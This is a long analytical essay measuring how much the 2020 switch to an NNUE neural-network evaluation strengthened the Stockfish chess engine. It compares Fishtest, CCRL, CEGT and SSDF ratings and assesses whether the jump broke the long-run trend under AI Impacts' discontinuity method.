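The network would look better than it was if the new code had slowed down or otherwise harmed the handcrafted evaluation. The developers checked this in another test at 10+0.1 and found no significant loss of strength in the program with its handcrafted evaluation, according to their notes on the merge, quoted in the forum thread *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817) (32 Thread Test)*.

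The 90 points already account for the network's lower speed. In a 2023 experiment described in *Useful data*, the developers disabled the shortcut for updating the network's first layer. Stockfish ran 46% slower and lost 68 points, give or take 9.5. The network had changed by then, so the figure may not apply exactly to 2020, but without the shortcut most of the original gain might have disappeared.

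Chess.com's tournaments allowed another comparison later in the year. *Chess.com Computer Ratings* (2020) lists Stockfish separately from "Stockfish Classic", which, judging by its name, is the version with the handcrafted evaluation. Stockfish was 66 points ahead in bullet, the fastest category, and 27 ahead in blitz. Stockfish Classic had played only 399 bullet games and 1,060 blitz games, so these gaps are much less precise than Fishtest's. If no games were drawn, the margin of error for the blitz gap would be about as large as the gap itself.

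#### Endgames

A test on the Stockfish wiki suggests that some of the improvement was in simple endgames. The developers played each version with and without endgame tables for up to six pieces. The tables added 15.8 points to Stockfish 11 but only 7.2 to Stockfish 12, each with a margin of about 1.5. From version 6 to version 11, the gain had stayed between 14.5 and 16.5 points. Most likely, the tables helped Stockfish 12 less because its network already judged many simple endgames correctly.

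### How much came from other changes?

Developers had kept improving the handcrafted version after January. In Pohl's July test, the NNUE build was 94 points above Stockfish 11 but only 61 above the ordinary development version of 17 July, which suggests that half a year of work had added 33 points before NNUE. TalkChess forum member zullil made a similar estimate on 4 August, putting the new version about 120 points above Stockfish 11 when its lead over the development version was about 90.

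Progress sped up after the merge. In *Progress of Stockfish in 6 days* (2020), Laskos matched Stockfish against its version from six days earlier in 1,000 games, with six seconds a side plus a tenth of a second a move. The newer version won 301, drew 499 and lost 200, a gain of 35 rating points with a margin of error of about 15. He called the pace "hilarious" and expected another 50 points within a month or two.

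Part of this gain came from speed. Laskos found the program 8% to 9% faster than it had been six days earlier, probably in part because of the switch to a hybrid evaluation. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* dates that switch to the day of the merge. By the measurements in *Useful data*, an 8% increase in speed is worth about 14 points at 10+0.1. The other 20 or so points would have come from better networks and changes to the search.

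| Step | Gain in Elo | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Other changes, January to 17 July | 33 | Pohl's list |
| Network in place of the handcrafted evaluation | 93 | Fishtest, 10+0.1 |
| First six days after the merge | 35 | Laskos, 6+0.1 |
| Total | 161 | |

The total is close to the Computer Chess Index's 168 points at 8+0.08. Some of that agreement must be luck, because different testers measured the three steps under different conditions, and the developers had three more weeks before the release.

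By this calculation, the switch of evaluation accounts for 58% of the gain. On Pohl's list it accounts for 61 of the 94 points, or 65%, and Fishtest's figures of 90 points at the merge and 130 at release give 69%. These percentages are closer together than the Elo figures, so it seems safe to attribute about three-fifths to two-thirds of the improvement to the switch.

The network's share of the gain is larger if it includes the improvements that followed from it. These are the better networks of August and, arguably, the search changes that the new scores made possible. In its release announcement, the Stockfish team credited the jump to the network "and associated tuning of the engine as a whole". If NNUE gets credit for the whole gain after the merge, its share rises to 128 of 161 points, or about 80%.

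According to Pohl, the developers normally released a new version of Stockfish once it was about 50 points stronger than the last, as Stockfish 11 had been. The 94 points he measured in July were nearly two releases' worth of improvement, and he wrote that the test build already played almost at the level of a future Stockfish 13.

### Did other engines make the same jump?

If only Stockfish had gained from a network, the explanation might be its unusually large group of volunteers or the quality of its search. Several other engines also adopted NNUE or a similar network, and testers measured these gains:

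| Engine | Versions compared | List | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igel | 2.7.0 NNUE over 2.5.0 | FGRL, 60 min + 15 s | 157 |
| Komodo | Dragon over Komodo | Chess.com blitz | 52 |
| Komodo | Dragon over Komodo | Chess.com rapid | 107 |
| Komodo | Dragon 2.51 over the best version without NNUE | SSDF | more than 100 |
| RubiChess | 1.9NN over 1.8 | CEGT | 77 |
| Booot | 7 over 6.5 | SSDF | 42 |

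Igel made the largest jump. It gained 157 points on the slowest FGRL list, three times as much as Stockfish 12 did there. Schüle then reported another 68 points on CEGT's 40/20 list for Igel's next network version, 2.8.0. Even after that, Igel was rated 3243, about 300 points below Stockfish 12. Igel's handcrafted evaluation was probably weaker than Stockfish's, which had been tested for years, so a network had more to improve.

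Dragon, the NNUE engine from the Komodo team, first appeared in Chess.com's tournaments in November 2020. Its leads over Komodo there are imprecise because it had played only 254 blitz games and 120 rapid ones. Its lead of more than 100 points over the last handcrafted Komodo on SSDF's list is less likely to be due to chance, but it includes a further year of development. That lead also makes SSDF's result for Stockfish look odder, because Stockfish gained only about 20 points on the same list.

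None of these comparisons isolates the network's effect as well as Fishtest's, because the releases compared also differ in other ways. Igel's comparison, for example, skips version 2.6. The gains may not be fully independent of Stockfish either. In December 2020, Schüle wrote that CEGT did not want to test engines that merely replaced their own evaluation with Stockfish's network. But he said that testers could not see what a programmer had done, and that the list already contained engines with this problem. A gain from a borrowed network would be evidence that Stockfish's network worked with another search, but not that another team could train one as good.

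Even so, the work of Stockfish's team probably doesn't explain all these gains. The team had added only 33 points in the half-year before the switch, while engines by several other programmers gained 42 to 157 points with their first networks. In Chess.com's blitz games, Komodo was 34 points behind Stockfish Classic, while Dragon, the version of Komodo with a network, was 18 points ahead of it. The ratings are too imprecise to be sure that Dragon was stronger than Stockfish Classic, but a network had apparently been enough to bring Komodo level with the best handcrafted engine.

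## Why do the rating lists disagree about the same jump?

In October 2021, Stockfish 12 on one core was 43 points above Stockfish 11 on CCRL's 40/15 list and 95 points above it on CEGT's 40/20 list. Ed Schröder posted the two figures in the forum thread *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* and asked for an explanation. The two groups' use of different rating software, which was the popular answer, accounts for only about 10 of the 52 points. The number of draws, the choice of opponents and the openings also change the gap, and each can matter more than the software.

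### Draws

The Elo formula uses only the average score, and draws pull that score towards 50%. A member posting as Ajedrecista worked out the effect in *Stockfish 12 is released today!*, a thread started by Nay Lin Tun (2020). Suppose one engine wins ten games for each game it loses. If 60% of the games end in draws, it wins 36.4% and loses 3.6%:

score = 0.364 + 0.60/2 = 0.664

lead = 400 · log₁₀(0.664 / 0.336) = 118 points

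If 85% of the games end in draws, it wins 13.6% and loses 1.4%:

score = 0.136 + 0.85/2 = 0.561

lead = 400 · log₁₀(0.561 / 0.439) = 43 points

If an engine wins ten games for each loss and draws a share d of its games, its rating lead is 400 · log₁₀((20 − 9d) / (2 + 9d)) points. The lead falls from 400 points with no draws to 14 points with 95% draws.

Engines draw more often when they have more time, so the same superiority usually produces a smaller rating lead in longer games. Silver and colleagues also noted this compression. In Kaufman's match between Stockfish 12 and Stockfish 11, Stockfish 12 won 9.5 games for each loss and drew 60% of games, which gave it a lead of 116 points. With the same ratio of wins to losses, the lead would have been 71 points with 75% draws and 42 points with 85%. Differences in draw rate alone could therefore produce most of the range on the rating lists.

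However, the ratio of wins to losses can change. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers tested the engine with the network against the same engine without it. The version with the network won 2.8 games for each loss in the faster test and about 4.7 in the slower one. The draw rate rose from 45% to 61% in the slower test, which would have cut the lead from 93 points to about 65 if the ratio had stayed the same. Because the ratio rose, the lead was 89.

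In the Computer Chess Index's more controlled tests, the gap shrank from 168 points to 90 in slower games. But game speed can't explain the difference between CCRL and CEGT, whose main lists use similar time controls.

Kaufman suggested a solution in the *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* thread. Testers would play each opening twice with the colours swapped, discard every pair of games that ended 1–1, and calculate ratings from the rest. He expected the results to depend much less on the time control. Stockfish's August 2020 tests allow a rough check. If each untied pair counts as one game, the network's lead was 220 points in the faster test and 309 in the slower one. The lead therefore grew with more computation, whereas it shrank slightly under the ordinary formula. Another member replied that Fishtest already used a measure based on pairs, called normalized Elo. Kaufman asked whether it would work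 for a whole pool in which strong engines draw 90% of their games and weak ones 30%.

### How BayesElo and Ordo treat draws

Between 2006 and October 2021, the rating of the best single-processor engine rose 585 points on CCRL, from 2921 to 3506, and 778 points on CEGT, from 2807 to 3585, according to Schröder's comparison on rebel13.nl's *Rating Lists* page. CCRL calculates its ratings with a program called BayesElo, and CEGT uses one called Ordo. Schröder reports Kaufman's suggestion that the gains differ because BayesElo counts draws twice.

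Ordo works much like the ordinary Elo formula. It calculates all the ratings together from all the results (Ballicora, *ORDO*, 2015). A draw counts as half a win and half a loss, so two draws have the same effect as one win and one loss.

BayesElo instead estimates separate chances for a win, a draw and a loss. If one engine is rated D points above another, and we ignore the advantage of playing White, then

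P(win) = F(D − k)

P(loss) = F(−D − k)

P(draw) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss)

where F(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)) and k is a setting called drawElo. A higher k means more draws. In these formulas the chance of a draw is always a fixed multiple of the chance of a win times the chance of a loss. When BayesElo looks for the ratings that best fit the results, one draw therefore has the same effect as one win and one loss together.

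In an example from H. G. Muller, quoted by Kaufman in *The IPON BayesElo mystery solved*, an engine wins one game and draws one, scoring 75%. BayesElo treats this exactly like two wins and a loss, which is a score of 67%. Kaufman also passed on a larger example from Mark Watkins. A score of 76% over 100 games is worth 200 points by the ordinary formula, but BayesElo's default settings give anything from about 160 points, for 52 wins and 48 draws, to about 240, for 76 wins and 24 losses. The top engines draw most of their games with each other, so BayesElo compresses ratings most at the top of the list.

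Muller thought the double counting was correct. He wrote in *EloStat, Bayeselo and Ordo* that analysis of real computer games had confirmed it, and that software without it exaggerated the differences between strong and weak engines. Laskos tested it on some 50,000 engine games in *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws* and found that treating two draws as equal to one win and one loss fit the results better. By his statistical test, if BayesElo's rule were correct, chance would produce a misfit as bad as the one he found less than once in 1,000 times, compared with about one time in ten for the two-draw rule.

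Daniel Shawul, another programmer, called Laskos's method "seriously flawed" because it measured how well each rule fitted old results instead of how well it predicted new ones. But Shawul's work had also favoured the two-draw rule for computer chess. The evidence seems to go against BayesElo's original treatment, even if Laskos's test was not the best way to show it.

#### The prior

BayesElo also starts from an assumption, known as a prior, that engines are probably close in strength, so it needs many games to rate them far apart. *Bayesian Elo Rating*, Coulom's documentation for the program, gives an example in which a single win produces a lead of 82 points and ten wins out of ten produce a lead of 338.

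Ballicora objected that 3 points out of 4 and 300 out of 400 should give the same rating with different margins of error. Muller replied that a score of 3 out of 4 is mostly luck. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads three times out of four, the average estimate of its chance of heads is 2/3, not 3/4. Laskos said this correction almost disappears by 90 games, and Muller agreed that it should be negligible in a plain match of that length.

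The prior therefore matters little for engines with hundreds of games. In *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, Hair found that nearly removing the prior changed the spread of ratings in one database by 0.57%, while fitting drawElo to that database changed it by 7.6%.

### How much of the difference comes from the software?

The best test is to run the same games through both programs. A CCRL tester who posts as Modern Times did this with the 40/15 database, in the thread where Kaufman had made his proposal. Ordo put Stockfish 12 52 points ahead of Stockfish 11, compared with 43 on the published list. The tester concluded that the software wasn't making much difference.

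Schröder had first got 87 points from Ordo, close to CEGT's figure. But he had fixed four engines at their existing CCRL ratings, including Stockfish 11 at 3433. That kept Stockfish 11 on BayesElo's compressed scale, while Ordo could still adjust Stockfish 12's rating. When he removed the fixed ratings, he got 53 points.

So changing the software reduces the 52-point difference by about 10 points, to about 42. CCRL's blitz list also used BayesElo and showed a gap of about 110 points, which again suggests that the software was not the main cause. Chance could explain part of the remaining difference. If each of the four ratings has a margin of error of 15 points, the margin on the difference between the two gaps is about 30.

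The rating software may explain more of the disagreement over the whole period from 2006 to 2021. Ordo widened the gap between Stockfish 11 and 12 by 23%. Increasing CCRL's 585 points by the same percentage would add about 135 points, or 70% of the 193-point difference between the lists. That is probably an overestimate, because engines drew less often in the earlier years. Hair's figure of 7.6% would add only about 45 points.

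Of the 193 points, 87 come from 2020, when the top rating rose 125 points on CEGT and 38 on CCRL. About 30 of those 87 points come from differences in which Stockfish versions the lists had tested by the end of 2019, not from their rating methods. CEGT's best engine at that point was still Stockfish 10, so its gain for 2020 includes the step from version 10 to version 11. CCRL had already tested a development version from December 2019 that was about as strong as Stockfish 11.

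#### CCRL's correction in 2024

Coulom set BayesElo's default drawElo by fitting it to 29,610 games from an older series of engine tournaments. The default, 97.3, implies that two equal engines draw 27% of their games. In January 2024, Modern Times reported in *CCRL question re bayeselo* that the draw rate in CCRL's complete 40/15 database was 49.59%. Another tester had BayesElo fit drawElo to the same database and got 194, almost exactly twice the default.

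In January 2024, CCRL recalculated all its lists with settings fitted to its own games, and the overall spread of ratings became similar to Ordo's. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, noticed that many engines in the middle and lower parts of the blitz list had lost about 120 points, while Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50, although the engines themselves had not changed. A CCRL gap from before the recalculation, such as the 43 points for Stockfish 12, is therefore on a different scale from a later one.

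The correction only partly fixed the problem. Michel, another contributor to the discussion of CCRL's settings, pointed out that two strong engines draw more often than two weak ones with the same rating difference, so no single drawElo suits a whole list. Kaufman expected the top of the list to stay somewhat compressed and the bottom to be too spread out.

### Self-play exaggerates gains

In a self-play test, the newer version often finds the moves the older one finds and a few more, which probably helps it win more consistently than it would against an unrelated program.

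*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the two kinds of measurement from Stockfish 3 in 2013 to Stockfish 13 in 2021. The developers' self-play tests showed a gain of 631 points over that period, 66% more than the 379 points shown by CCRL.

Some of that excess must come from BayesElo. Ordo stretched the gap between versions 11 and 12 by 23%. If it stretched the 379 points by the same proportion, they would become about 467, and the self-play figure would be only 35% higher. Dividing Fishtest's 130 points for Stockfish 12 by 1.35 gives 96, almost the same as CEGT's 97 from September 2020. The match is partly luck, because the time periods and test conditions differ, but self-play could well account for most of the difference between Fishtest and CEGT.

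### When one thread beat eight

The choice of opponents can also distort a list of unrelated engines. In October 2020, Feh (2020), in *CCRL flawed testing*, pointed out that CCRL's blitz list ranked Stockfish 12 on one thread above the same program on eight:

| | One thread | Eight threads |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 3666 ± 22 | 3658 ± 28 |
| Score | 89.3% | 63.4% |
| Opponents' average, relative to Stockfish | −326 | −75 |
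| Draws | 21.0% | 70.7% |

The one-thread version had mostly beaten much weaker engines. Laskos said that five of the eight-thread version's six opponents were Leela-type engines, and that such engines compress rating differences when they play alpha-beta engines. He estimated that going from one core to eight was equivalent to at least 2.5 doublings of thinking time, each adding 40 points or more, so the eight-thread version should have been well over 80 points ahead, and more likely 120 to 140.

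A member posting as mwyoung replied that Laskos had no data for Stockfish 12 on eight cores, and that the program might simply gain less from extra cores than its predecessors had. mwyoung then ran four matches of 200 games each, at two minutes a side plus one second a move:

| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11, 8 cores against 1 | 81 | 118 | 1 | 147 |
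| Stockfish 12, 8 cores against 1 | 44 | 156 | 0 | 78 |
| Build of 5 October 2020, 8 cores against 1 | 31 | 169 | 0 | 54 |
| Same build, 16 cores against 8 | 2 | 197 | 1 | 2 |

Laskos's estimate was too high for Stockfish 12, but the anomaly was real, because 78 points is still far outside the 36-point margin around CCRL's −8.

We can't tell from these matches whether the network made extra cores less useful, which was mwyoung's conclusion. The eight-core side lost only one of the 600 games in the first three matches. An unbeaten engine's lead depends only on how many games it draws, and an engine that draws 156 of 200 games can lead by at most 78 points. The eight-core side may have won fewer games because the extra cores helped less, or because Stockfish 12 on one core had become so strong that even a much better opponent could seldom beat it.

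#### Does the model fail?

The tester Modern Times admitted in the thread that CCRL had probably been unwise to publish the first few games alone, and added that the choice of opponents had been less critical before neural networks. Muller answered that the rating model was wrong, because with a correct model "it should not matter how you select opponents". He suggested that each engine might need two ratings, one against alpha-beta engines and one against neural-network engines like Leela.

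His argument concerns a basic assumption of the Elo scale, that one number describes a player's strength against everyone. If Stockfish does relatively better against one kind of engine than another, its rating is an average that depends on how many of each kind it has played. More games against the same opponents would make that average more precise, but it would still depend on the mix of opponents.

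The testers responded by playing more games against a wider range of opponents. After the next update, the eight-thread version led by 48 points in Ordo, and Modern Times expected a lead of about 30 in BayesElo. The one-thread version had not yet played the graphics-card engines that the eight-thread version had faced, and the tester thought those games might lower the one-thread version's rating and widen the gap. Modern Times agreed that finding the cause would take structured tests with the same opponents, hardware and conditions.

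CCRL had a milder case before NNUE. Henk Drost recalled in the same thread that its blitz list had ranked Stockfish 9 above Stockfish 10 on four cores for a long time. Different groups of opponents seem to have caused that too.

### Opening books

An opening book changes ratings mainly by changing how often engines draw. Strong engines draw nearly every game from very balanced openings. Very unbalanced openings also hide differences in strength, as in Lai's extreme case. The measured differences are largest with openings between these extremes.

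In the tournament among Stockfish versions, the choice of openings alone changed the gap between versions 11 and 12 by 43 points. That is over four times the effect of the rating software on CCRL's gap.

CCRL's tester used one opening book for Stockfish 12's 40/15 games on one core and another for its games on four cores, both cut off after eight moves. The tester could not say whether Stockfish 11 had used the same books. Books and opponents are therefore the most likely sources of most of the remaining 42-point difference from CEGT, but no one has measured their separate effects by testing both versions with CCRL's books against CEGT's opponents, or with CEGT's books against CCRL's opponents.

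According to Michel, BayesElo also doesn't properly allow for heavily unbalanced openings that testers replay with colours reversed.

### Old ratings drift

An engine's rating can change after it has stopped playing, because the software recalculates the whole list whenever new games are added. In August 2025, Yves De Billoëz told CCRL that the same version of his engine, Belofte, was losing about five points every few months on the blitz list. He suspected that new engines at the top were taking points from those below.

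His comparison with the January list showed a less simple pattern. Ratings below 1600 had mostly fallen, those around 2700 had mostly risen, and those above that had fallen slightly. Readers can make such comparisons with old lists on CCRL's website, but Modern Times warned that the blitz list was still building up in its first years after 2020.

Drift has little effect on the gap between two engines if both ratings come from the same edition of a list. On CEGT's 40/20 list, Stockfish 11 fell from 3447 in September 2020 to 3435 in October 2021, and Stockfish 12 fell from 3544 to 3530. The gap only changed from 97 points to 95. Subtracting Stockfish 11's 2020 rating from Stockfish 12's 2021 rating would have given 83.

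### Which figure to use

The best figures for the neural network's effect on Stockfish itself are the 93 and 89 points from the developers' August 2020 tests with the network switched on and off. The 116 to 130 points from direct matches better predict how Stockfish 12 would do against Stockfish 11, at least in fairly fast games.

A rating list is most useful for judging how far Stockfish pulled ahead of other engines when its time control and number of cores are close to those the reader is interested in. For slow games, CEGT's figures of 97 points on one core and 62 on four are more useful than CCRL's 44 and 40, because CEGT uses Ordo, which compresses the rating gaps between top engines less.

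To see whether progress sped up in 2020, we have to compare a list's gain that year with the same list's gains in earlier years, because a scale that makes the 2020 jump look small may have made earlier gains look small too.

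## Does the 2020 jump break the long-run trend?

Neural network evaluation put Stockfish about one and a half to four years ahead of its earlier rate of progress, depending on how much time the engines had. But the top rating rose unusually fast in 2020 on only one of the three long-running rating lists, CEGT. On CCRL it rose about as much as in an average year, and on SSDF slightly less.

Dividing a rating gain by the earlier yearly rate converts it to years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, developed a standard method for this and applied it to chess shortly before Stockfish adopted NNUE.

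### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) began with a disagreement about whether AI's abilities would leap suddenly on the way to human level. The researchers reasoned that the history of other technologies would at least provide a baseline, so they looked for sudden breaks in records of such things as warship tonnage and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

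They call such a break a discontinuity and measure it in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation, which amounts to

size = (new value − last value) / (earlier rate per year) − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five of those years have passed, so the measure reached its new level 95 years early. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once counts as a jump of zero years.

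The earlier rate is the average slope between the first and last points of a period that the researchers choose. They normally assume that progress is either linear or exponential. They call a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. They call a jump robust if they judge by eye that the earlier trend was regular enough to make the new point a clear departure.

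Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had at least one substantial jump. In one of the largest, nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. But the researchers deliberately chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how often such jumps happen.

Chess was one of the 18 trends without a ten-year jump. Another was image recognition, where AlexNet, a neural network, won the main competition by a wide margin in 2012. The image recognition record covered only two years before AlexNet, so the chess record, which goes back to 1984, is a much better test.

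### The four-year jump of 2008

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used the rating of SSDF's top program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The researchers had the ratings second-hand and did not verify them. Assuming a linear trend, they found no jump of ten years or more, but they did find one of four years in 2008, which they thought notable because progress was otherwise so regular. The year-end ratings reproduce it:

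rate, 1984 to 2007 = (2935 − 1631) / 23 = 56.7 points a year

size = (3238 − 2935) / 56.7 − 1 = 4.3 years

SSDF had moved its top program from a 1.2 GHz Athlon to a four-core 2.4 GHz Q6600 at the same time as Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1. To separate the two effects, AI Impacts quotes Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Grace noted that CCRL and CEGT also recorded big jumps around that time without changing their hardware, so the new Rybka must account for part of the gain. The average program on SSDF's list gained 120 points, and Grace attributed roughly 120 points of Rybka's gain to the new computer.

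The yearly figures in rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* suggest that this is incomplete. In 2008, the top single-processor rating rose 87 points on CCRL and 107 on CEGT. Adding the average program's 120 points gives 207 to 227, well short of SSDF's 303. Extra cores probably explain most of the rest, because SSDF's top program went from one core to four. CEGT rated Rybka 2.3.2a at 2813 on one processor and Rybka 3 at 2999 on four, a difference of 186. Adding 120 to that gives 306, although some of those 120 points may also have come from extra cores.

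SSDF's top rating then rose only 3 points in five years, to 3241 at the end of 2013. The 2008 jump had put it several years ahead of the pre-2008 trend, but by the end of 2013 it was 34 points below that trend, which would have reached 3275.

AI Impacts' chess study ends before NNUE. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a later AI Impacts page, extends the record to July 2020, when the top SSDF rating was 3558, up 29 points from 2019. The leader was still Stockfish 11, which used a handcrafted evaluation.

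### CEGT and CCRL in 2020

rebel13.nl lists the best engine on CCRL and CEGT for each year from 2006 to October 2021. The ratings seem to come from that month's editions of the lists, since Stockfish 12 has its October 2021 rating, so ratings that drift between editions should not be a problem.

On CEGT's single-processor list, the calculation is

rate, 2006 to 2019 = (3405 − 2807) / 13 = 46.0 points a year

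size = (3530 − 3405) / 46.0 − 1 = 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 years

and on CCRL's it is

rate, 2006 to 2019 = (3441 − 2921) / 13 = 40.0 points a year

size = (3479 − 3441) / 40.0 − 1 = −0.05 years

The next table adds the lists for four processors, and SSDF.

| List | Earlier rate, points a year | Gain in 2020 | Size of jump, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT, one processor | 46.0 | 125 | 1.7 |
| CEGT, four processors | 48.8 | 105 | 1.2 |
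| CCRL, one processor | 40.0 | 38 | 0.0 |
| CCRL, four processors | 37.3 | 37 | 0.0 |
| SSDF, since 1984 | 54.2 | 44 | −0.2 |

CEGT's top rating rose 125 points in 2020, its largest yearly gain, ahead of 107 in 2008. Yearly gains from 2007 to 2019 varied widely, from 0 to 107 points, with a standard deviation of 33, so 2020 was about 2.4 standard deviations above average. The gain looks less unusual over two years. The top rating rose 171 points over 2019 and 2020, compared with 166 over 2015 and 2016, when Komodo 9 and Stockfish 8 led the list with handcrafted evaluations.

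On CCRL, 2020 was an ordinary year. In seven of the previous thirteen years, the top rating had risen by more than 38 points.

#### Which version led in 2019?

CEGT and CCRL measure the 2020 gain from different baseline versions of Stockfish. Stockfish had no official release in 2019, so CEGT's leader at the end of that year was still Stockfish 10, from November 2018. CCRL's leader was a development version with another year of improvements.

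One way to treat the two lists alike is to count only official releases. CCRL's leader would then be Stockfish 10 at 3385 in 2019 and Stockfish 12 at about 3476 in 2020, a jump of 1.5 years, close to CEGT's 1.7. The other way is to count development versions on both lists. CEGT lacks the one needed, but Stockfish 11 can stand in for it because it came out only weeks into 2020. CEGT's jump then falls to 1.0 years.

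| 2019 leader | CEGT, years | CCRL, years |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Stockfish 11 on CEGT, development version on CCRL | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| None, counting from Stockfish 10 at the end of 2018 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison for official releases. If Stockfish 10 counts again as the leader for 2019, Stockfish 12's gain includes two years of work, but the formula subtracts only one year. Counting from the end of 2018 subtracts both years, and both lists then show a jump of about half a year.

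Modified copies of Stockfish also appear among CCRL's leaders, with asmFish in 2017 and ShashChess in 2020. ShashChess was only about 3 points above Stockfish 12, so it hardly affects the 2020 result. Such copies mattered more just before the merge. In a mid-2020 tournament of Stockfish relatives, SCCT rated a modified version 26 points above Stockfish 11 and a June development version 24 points above Stockfish 11, after 790 games each. Counting these programs raises the frontier before the merge and makes the jump smaller.

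### SSDF's last years

SSDF kept its list going until the end of 2023, so it covers three full years after Stockfish 12.

| End of year | Leader | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3406 | 40 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | 96 |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3529 | 27 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 44 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | 3578 | 5 |
| 2022 | Leela 0.28.2 | 3575 | −3 |
| 2023 | Leela 0.29.0 | 3586 | 11 |

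The arrival of Stockfish 9, whose evaluation was handcrafted, raised the top rating by more than twice as much as the arrival of NNUE did, and on the same eight-core machine. After 2020, the top rating rose only 13 points in three years. The 2021 and 2022 figures are from Sandin (2022), in *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-01-06* and *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31* respectively.

Rating drift makes the slowdown look somewhat worse than it was. On the final list, Sandin put Stockfish 10 at 3502, 27 points below its 2019 rating. Leela was 84 points ahead of Stockfish 10 on that list, a gain of 21 points a year over four years. Subtracting the original year-end ratings gives 14 points a year. Both rates are less than half the long-run average of 54 points a year.

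SSDF's slow games and separate opening books also made improvement at the top hard to detect. Jouni Uski commented under the December 2022 list that it was "more like book test". Sandin's lists from the end of 2022 and the end of 2023 show Stockfish 12 only 19 and 18 points above Stockfish 11, far less than other testers found.

#### The Our World in Data chart

Many people will have seen this record in *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), a chart from the statistics site Our World in Data that covers 1985 to 2023. For the years to 2019, its compilers read each year's top rating off a Chess.com video because they could not find the data in any other form. The video's main source was SSDF. From 2020 on, they took the ratings from SSDF's own archived lists.

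The two sets of data therefore meet exactly when NNUE arrived. Both trace back to SSDF, so the change of source probably makes little difference, but the chart can't show a bigger break than SSDF recorded. Tests of Stockfish with its network switched on and off show a gain of about 90 points, so a smooth line through 2020 doesn't mean that neural networks added little to chess engines.

The gain for 2023 also depends on which month's rating is used. Leela's SSDF rating was 3610 in May 2023 but had fallen to 3586 by December as Leela played more games. The gain is 35 points with the May rating and 11 with the December rating.

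### One engine on one kind of machine

The Computer Chess Index avoids several of these problems because it has tested every official Stockfish release since version 8 under the same conditions. It also gives exact release dates.

Stockfish 8 came out on 1 November 2016 and Stockfish 11 on 18 January 2020, 3.21 years later. Stockfish 12 followed after another 0.62 years. At the fastest time control, the calculation is

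rate, version 8 to 11 = (3158 − 3032) / 3.21 = 39.2 points a year

size = (3326 − 3158) / 39.2 − 0.62 = 4.3 − 0.6 = 3.7 years

| | 8+0.08 | 60+0.6 | 144+1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8 to 11, points a year | 39 | 32 | 41 |
| Gain of version 12, points | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| Size of jump, years | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Version 12 to 18, points a year | 42 | 26 | 25 |

All three time controls show a jump, and it is smaller in slower games. The result at the slowest time control is nearly the same as on CEGT's single-processor list.

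The index doesn't give margins of error, but some of its ratings are in an unlikely order. At the slowest time control, Stockfish 9 is 4 points above Stockfish 10, and Stockfish 14.1 is 7 points above Stockfish 15. If a rating can be off by about ten points, the jump sizes are uncertain by at least a few tenths of a year.

### A single step or faster growth?

A better evaluation could raise an engine's rating once without changing the rate of later progress, or it could also speed up progress in every later year. If it sped up later progress, the rating trend should have stayed steeper after 2020 than it was before.

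On average, the 2020 jump didn't break the long-run trend. From Stockfish 12 to Stockfish 18, the index rose 42 points a year at the fastest time control, about the same as before NNUE. At the other two time controls, the rate fell from 32 to 26 points a year and from 41 to 25.

But the average hides a burst of progress just after the switch:

| Period | 8+0.08 | 60+0.6 | 144+1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
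| November 2016 to January 2020 (version 8 to 11) | 39 | 32 | 41 |
| September 2020 to October 2021 (version 12 to 14.1) | 106 | 79 | 66 |
| October 2021 to January 2026 (version 14.1 to 18) | 25 | 11 | 14 |

For about fourteen months after Stockfish 12, the program improved at 1.6 to 2.7 times its old rate, measured in rating points a year. During that time the developers were training larger networks and had begun to use positions evaluated by Leela. After October 2021, progress slowed to well below the old rate.

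It therefore seems reasonable to treat the period from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 14.1 as one event, in which the developers adopted a new kind of evaluation and then made the easier improvements to it. Over those 1.78 years, Stockfish gained 290, 196 and 166 points at the three time controls. The same formula puts it 5.6, 4.3 and 2.3 years ahead of the old trend. These jumps are larger than those of Stockfish 12 alone, but the largest, 5.6 years, is only a little over half of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

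Progress wasn't smooth even during the burst. The forum thread *Stockfish developmental progess on pause?* discusses tests from late 2020, in which NextChessMove played each new development version against Stockfish 7 in 20,000 games. Ten of 14 consecutive versions had been more than 365 points ahead, but the next 15 were all below 365. The member who noticed this suspected either chance or a bug. By the usual formula, the margin of error on each test is up to about 5 points, so a small loss of strength is possible. However, the index shows that the next release was stronger again.

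#### How long did the lead over the old trend last?

If the pre-NNUE trends had continued after January 2020, Stockfish would have gained 39, 32 or 41 points a year. Extending those trends to 31 January 2026, when Stockfish 18 came out, shows how much of its lead over them remained.

| | 8+0.08 | 60+0.6 | 144+1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend in January 2026 | 3395 | 3579 | 3686 |
| Stockfish 18 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |
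| Difference, points | 158 | 48 | −21 |
| Difference, years | 4.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

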